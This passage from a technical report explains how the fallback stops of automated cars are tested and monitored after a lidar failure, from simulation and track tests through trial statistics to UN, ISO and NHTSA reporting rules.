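| 2.0 s | Hits the car at 54 km/h |
| 3.0 s | Hits the car at 78 km/h |

The delay in detecting a fault depends on the kind of fault. If someone unplugs the lidar, its heartbeat (a regular status signal) stops, and a monitor might detect this within 0.2 seconds. If the lidar keeps sending the same image, detection might take two seconds. Engineers who simulate only the unplugged sensor would approve a design in which the vehicle can hit a stationary car at 54 km/h.

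Fallback tests also have to record whether the fallback began, and when. The ReSMap experiment injected faults into recorded drives, and one network kept drawing lanes after losing all its cameras. That result doesn't show whether a car would notice the loss. Fallback tests also need a simulator in which other vehicles react when the car brakes suddenly, because vehicles in recorded traffic can't react.

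Choosing the moments of failure at random wastes most of the test runs. If only one moment in 100,000 on a motorway has a stationary vehicle in the dangerous stretch, 20,000 random runs have an 82% chance of including none. Engineers therefore choose dangerous moments on purpose. This finds more faults, but the share of runs that end badly is no longer an estimate of how often the fallback would fail on the road.

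When fallbacks are tested in simulation, the simulated lidar is the weakest part. A real lidar with water in its housing may fail for a tenth of a second at a time, or lose range on one side only, and developers can't program these faults into a simulator unless they know about them. An amendment proposed in June 2026 to the UN's Global Technical Regulation would require manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. A simulator that reproduces a working lidar well may reproduce a failing one poorly, so the documentation should cover the two separately.

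### Tests on real hardware

A test bench runs the car's real computers and network, and often its brakes, while a simulator supplies the sensor data. Engineers can cut the lidar's power and time the response. In an invented example, the monitor takes 0.3 seconds to detect the failure, the software takes 0.2 to choose a response, the network takes 0.1 to deliver the command and the brakes take 0.4 to build up pressure. The total is 1.0 seconds, just inside a limit of 1.1. If the computer is busy and the software takes twice as long, the total rises to 1.2 seconds and the car misses the limit.

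A simulation would probably use the delays in the specification and miss this. Bench tests can also reveal dependencies between parts that the drawings don't show. For example, a short circuit in the lidar might blow a fuse that also supplies the front camera, so the car loses both. In a climate chamber, engineers can add heat, vibration and water until the sensor fails by itself, record its data as it fails, and use the recording in the simulator.

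Bench tests can't show how a car will brake on a wet road with traffic behind it, or how a new lidar's seals will hold up after eight winters.

### Track tests for straight and in-lane stops

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) includes test procedures for the two simplest stops, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. A basic function test covers the manoeuvre, and a human takeover test covers a person taking control during it. Each test specifies a procedure and the results the tester must confirm.

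The standard has requirements for both stops under the same five headings. The table applies them to the lidar failure, with illustrative pass criteria.

| ISO's heading | Straight stop | In-lane stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operational speed | The speed never exceeds 110 km/h | The same |
| Detection capability | The remaining sensors detect a target car ahead at the distance the manufacturer claims | They also detect both lane boundaries |
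| Acceleration control | The motor adds no speed once the manoeuvre begins | The same |
| Lateral control | The car drifts sideways by less than 0.85 m on a straight road | All four wheels stay inside the lane, including on a bend |
| Location of the stop | Within 150 m of where the lidar failed | Within 150 m, in the original lane |

The sideways limit of 0.85 metres, the same margin the car had in the earlier lane example, is hard to meet in a straight stop. Over 117 metres of braking, a heading error of just over 0.4 degrees uses all of it.

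ISO's general requirements also cover braking, staying stationary, resuming the trip and informing people inside and outside the car. Restoring the lidar data halfway through the stop is a good way to test several of these at once. Because the standard rules out an automatic return to normal driving, the car should still finish the stop and stay there.

A target car on the track makes the test result harder to interpret. ISO explains that collision avoidance runs independently of the fallback manoeuvre and in parallel with it, so the test car may stop in time because its emergency braking detected the target, even if the fallback was too slow. Engineers should run the test with and without a target and check which function applied the brakes.

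The ISO procedures also leave out part of the 1.1 seconds, because the standard doesn't cover detecting the failure or deciding to stop. A car that takes two seconds to detect a failed lidar and then brakes correctly could pass a test that starts timing when braking begins.

Part 1 has no procedure for shoulder stops, which a motorway car would usually prefer. ISO has left those to Part 2.

### Evidence for approval under UN Regulation 185

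UN Regulation 185, which is not yet in force, relies less on fixed tests than ISO 23793-1. UNECE lists virtual, track and real-world testing, which the manufacturer uses to support its safety case. An assessor can then run confirmatory tests. The June amendment to the matching Global Technical Regulation would have the manufacturer describe how each feature responds to failures, for instance with a fallback, with redundant or different systems, or by removing some automated functions. If the lidar fails, the manufacturer might say that radar and cameras keep the car in its lane while it brakes.

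In the annexes, the table that now refers to a "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" also includes a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s². A tester with instruments in the car can easily check whether it braked harder than that. In May 2026 the drafters removed the square brackets around the threshold in the Global Technical Regulation, according to UNECE. Such brackets mark unsettled text, so the figure is now firm.

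Checking the end state is harder, because the UN text doesn't prescribe where the car should stop. China's new standard is more specific. As UNECE summarises it, a level 3 car must aim to stop safely at the roadside without obstructing traffic, or at least in its current lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A tester who disables only the forward lidar and finds the car stopped in the middle lane could therefore ask whether the failure was severe enough to justify stopping there.

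A European Commission proposal for draft guidance on the UN rules would let the assessor choose confirmatory scenarios inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it, and run them in simulation if the tools are suitable. For example, the assessor could test a lidar failure on a dry day, in the heaviest rain the designers allow, or just after the rain exceeds that limit. The last test would probably reveal the most, because the cameras and radar are also at their worst.

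The guidance doesn't specify how many fallback tests are enough. An earlier version referred to statistical methods for choosing the sample size, but the Commission removed this reference when it revised the text, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The revised text instead encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the total. A separate proposal encourages calculations of statistical significance for the number of people who take part in tests. Under that proposal, the participants should not all be engineers.

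Tests with people matter if a level 3 car responds to a failed lidar with a transition demand, which asks the driver to take over. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* describes a safety evaluation framework for limited-access highways, such as motorways, but it excludes misuse and the human-machine interface. A manufacturer that followed it would still need other tests to show that the driver notices the demand and responds well.

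### Supervised tests on public roads

With a safety driver at the wheel, engineers can test the fallback among other drivers who don't know about the test. They can withhold the lidar data from the ADS but keep recording it. The recording then shows what the ADS could not detect, such as a motorcycle beside the car, and whether its decision was sound or just lucky.

Other drivers on public roads haven't agreed to take part in tests, so a responsible company will not deliberately stop a car in a live motorway lane. Supervised road tests therefore suit milder responses, such as slowing down and taking the next exit. Testers can observe whether drivers behind brake late, tailgate or pull out sharply when the car slows.

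The safety driver also makes the results harder to interpret, since nobody knows how a manoeuvre would have ended if the driver hadn't intervened. Suppose 190 of 200 trials end well and the driver takes over in the other ten. Leaving out those ten gives a failure rate of zero, but if five of them would have ended badly, the real rate is 2.5%. Engineers can simulate the rest of each interrupted manoeuvre, but the result then depends on how well the simulator predicts what other drivers would do.

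Another draft guidance text filed with UNECE calls for a root-cause analysis if a car has a collision during testing. If the ADS contributed to the collision, the manufacturer must also show before approval that it has dealt with the causes.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the car has done n trials of the fallback without a failure. If the fallback fails with probability p each time, the chance of such a clean series is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

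(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a fallback works in all n independent trials, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A series of 100 trials without a failure therefore rules out only failure rates above about 3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,750 in total if one fails.

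Waiting for the trials to happen naturally takes a lot of driving. If a fallback of any kind occurs once in 10,000 miles, 3,000 of them take 30 million miles. A test fleet of 50 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need 12 years. A thousand robotaxis could do it in about seven months, but they would be carrying passengers before the trials were complete. If the forward lidar fails on a motorway only once in a million miles, even the thousand robotaxis would need 60 years to collect 3,000 trials of that one fallback. The company will have replaced both the software and the lidar long before then, and results from the old versions may not apply to the new ones.

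Staged trials avoid the wait because the engineers cause the failure themselves. At ten minutes each, 3,000 trials take 500 hours of track time.

The formula is valid only if the trials are independent, and staged trials often aren't. Suppose engineers run each of 30 set-ups 100 times. If the result depends almost entirely on the set-up, the 3,000 runs amount to about 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is close to 10% instead of 0.1%. Varying the speed, bend, traffic and type of fault gives much more information than repeating a test the car has already passed.

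The trials may also not resemble real failures. On a track, the fault usually begins at a known moment in good weather and stays the same until the car stops. A real lidar may fail, recover and fail again in heavy spray. Suppose the track reproduces 90% of real failures, and the fallback goes wrong in 1 in 1,000 of those. If it goes wrong in 5% of the remaining failures, the overall rate is:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059

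This is almost six times the target, and nearly all of it comes from failures that nobody staged.

The most useful approach is probably to estimate each part of the problem with the stage of testing that measures it best. Suppose the lidar fails once in a million miles, the monitor misses 1% of the failures, and the stop goes wrong in 1 in 1,000 of the failures the monitor catches. Missed failures then happen once in 100 million miles, and bad stops only about once in a billion. With those figures, another thousand track tests of the stop would be much less useful than better tests of the monitor. Proofs that a planned stop is free of collisions also leave out missed failures, since they cover only what happens after the ADS has detected a problem.

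### Measuring fallbacks in service

Once the cars are in service, real failures happen without anyone staging them. The manufacturer then needs measures that show whether the fallbacks are improving, and five measures cover most of what matters.

- Fallbacks per mile is the number of fallbacks divided by the distance driven with the ADS engaged.
- The share reaching the intended place is the number of cars that stopped where they should have, divided by the number that began a fallback. The company has to define the intended place in advance, or every stop will look like a success.
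- Conflicts during the manoeuvre are cases in which another road user had to brake or swerve sharply to avoid the car.
- Time stopped runs from standstill until the car is out of the way, with traffic lanes and shoulders counted separately.
- Missed fallbacks are cases in which the ADS should have begun a fallback and didn't.

The first depends heavily on what counts as a fallback. ISO doesn't count temporary stops within the ODD as minimal risk manoeuvres. Under that definition, a company could leave out many of the robotaxis that waited for remote confirmation in the San Francisco blackout, even though they blocked the road just as much.

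The company needs a threshold to count conflicts. European Commission research filed with UNECE in October 2026 tested candidate indicators on SHRP2, a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Each indicator's score was roughly the chance that it ranked a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving. The distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Both are useful, but SHRP2 records human drivers, so the ranking might differ for a car stopping in its lane with traffic closing in from behind.

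The measures also have to be read together, as this invented comparison of two software versions shows.

| Measure over 10 million miles | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks | 1,000 | 600 |
| Reached the intended place | 90% | 93% |
| Conflicts | 20 | 9 |
| Median time stopped in a lane | 12 min | 10 min |
| Missed fallbacks | 10 | 60 |

The new version's monitor is less sensitive, so it triggers fewer fallbacks but also misses 9% of the cases that need one, compared with 1% before (last row).

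Missed fallbacks are the hardest to count, because the ADS doesn't log a problem it hasn't detected. The company has to search for them in other ways, and it can estimate how many remain by comparing two independent searches. Suppose reviewers of recorded drives find 40 cases, workshops and remote staff report 30, and 20 cases are on both lists. The reports include half of the reviewers' cases. If they also include half of all cases, there are 60 in total. The two lists contain 50 different cases, so about ten are still undiscovered. The real number is higher if both searches tend to miss the same kind of failure, such as a slow loss of sensor range that never alarmed anyone.

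### What manufacturers must report under the UN rules

The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their cars in service and report certain events. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of draft guidance, these events include hardware failures that compromise a feature's ability to perform the whole driving task, so a failed forward lidar could well be reportable. They also include failures to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary.

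If a car loses its lidar, swerves in front of a lorry that has to brake hard, and stops in a live lane just beyond a bend, this heading does not apply, because the car has reached a mitigated risk condition. SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the heading misses conflicts on the way to a stop as well as unsafe stopping places.

It isn't clear that SAE wanted to close the gap. It cited the omission to justify its proposed wording of the guidance, and guidance can't add obligations that the regulation lacks. In another comment, SAE proposed removing collisions from a different part of the guidance because manufacturers already have to report them as critical occurrences. Manufacturers would therefore have to report a lorry hitting the stopped car, but might not have to report a near miss.

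The drafters discussed the gap but mostly postponed dealing with it. Their revised text of 17 July, listed by UNECE, added the situation where an ADS does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. A manufacturer might therefore have to report a stop in the lane if it promised a shoulder stop in its safety case, but not if it promised less. The revision also removed the provisions on the chosen stopping place. The group agreed to do more work on stops whose location could have contributed to a collision, but the summary mentions no similar plan for conflicts during the manoeuvre.

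That work falls to a new group, which holds its first session in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. In the meantime, some dangerous stops may be reported under other categories. Guidance proposed in July and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs covers systematic or repeated departures from the driving requirements, which should include a bad stop that recurs every week but might not include a single occurrence.

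Manufacturers have to report when a feature needed remote interaction to get through a driving situation, but according to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters decided to give no guidance on this. Two companies could therefore count the same request differently, which would make their fleets hard to compare.

### What the United States collects

In February 2026 Consumer Reports asked NHTSA for more information about fallbacks. It wanted reports to show whether the automated driving system (ADS) had left its operational design domain, whether a relevant system had failed, whether the ADS had asked a person to take over or started a move to a minimal risk condition, and whether anyone had helped remotely. It also wanted the number of miles driven with the ADS engaged, because crash counts mean little without it. In its January 2026 survey, 89% of Americans said companies should have to report collisions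 and other incidents that jeopardise safety.

The present monitoring system is based on crash reports. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), companies must report a crash involving an automated driving system (ADS) within five days if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They report many of the less serious crashes monthly. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports of ADS crashes a year.

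The form covers the first item on Consumer Reports' list by requiring the company to state whether the vehicle was inside its ODD. Companies can add other relevant details in a free-text field. But NHTSA declined in May to collect total mileage or near misses. It said the reports are meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that more data would add to the burden. It can still request mileage in an investigation.

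These rules produce some odd results when applied to the lidar failure. If the car brakes and two vehicles behind it collide, the company may have to report the crash even if neither vehicle touched its car, because the definition includes crashes that the car's braking contributed to. But the company does not have to report the car stopping in a live lane for half an hour if everyone manages to avoid it.

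A company also need not report a collision in which another vehicle hit its stopped car if the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000 and none of the more serious criteria apply. NHTSA chose these limits partly to filter out cases in which a stationary car was struck. That makes sense for a robotaxi bumped at a red light, but it can also leave out collisions that happened because the car stopped in a bad place.

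The ADS must also have been engaged within 30 seconds of the crash. If a system switches off once the car has stopped, as UN Regulation 157 requires of lane keeping systems, and a lorry hits the car a minute later, the order would not cover the crash, however serious it was. It would still cover a crash involving a robotaxi whose ADS stays engaged while it waits.

NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and has invited more data on the 30-second limit. When a fallback leaves a car in a traffic lane, a more logical period would run from when the car stops until somebody moves it.
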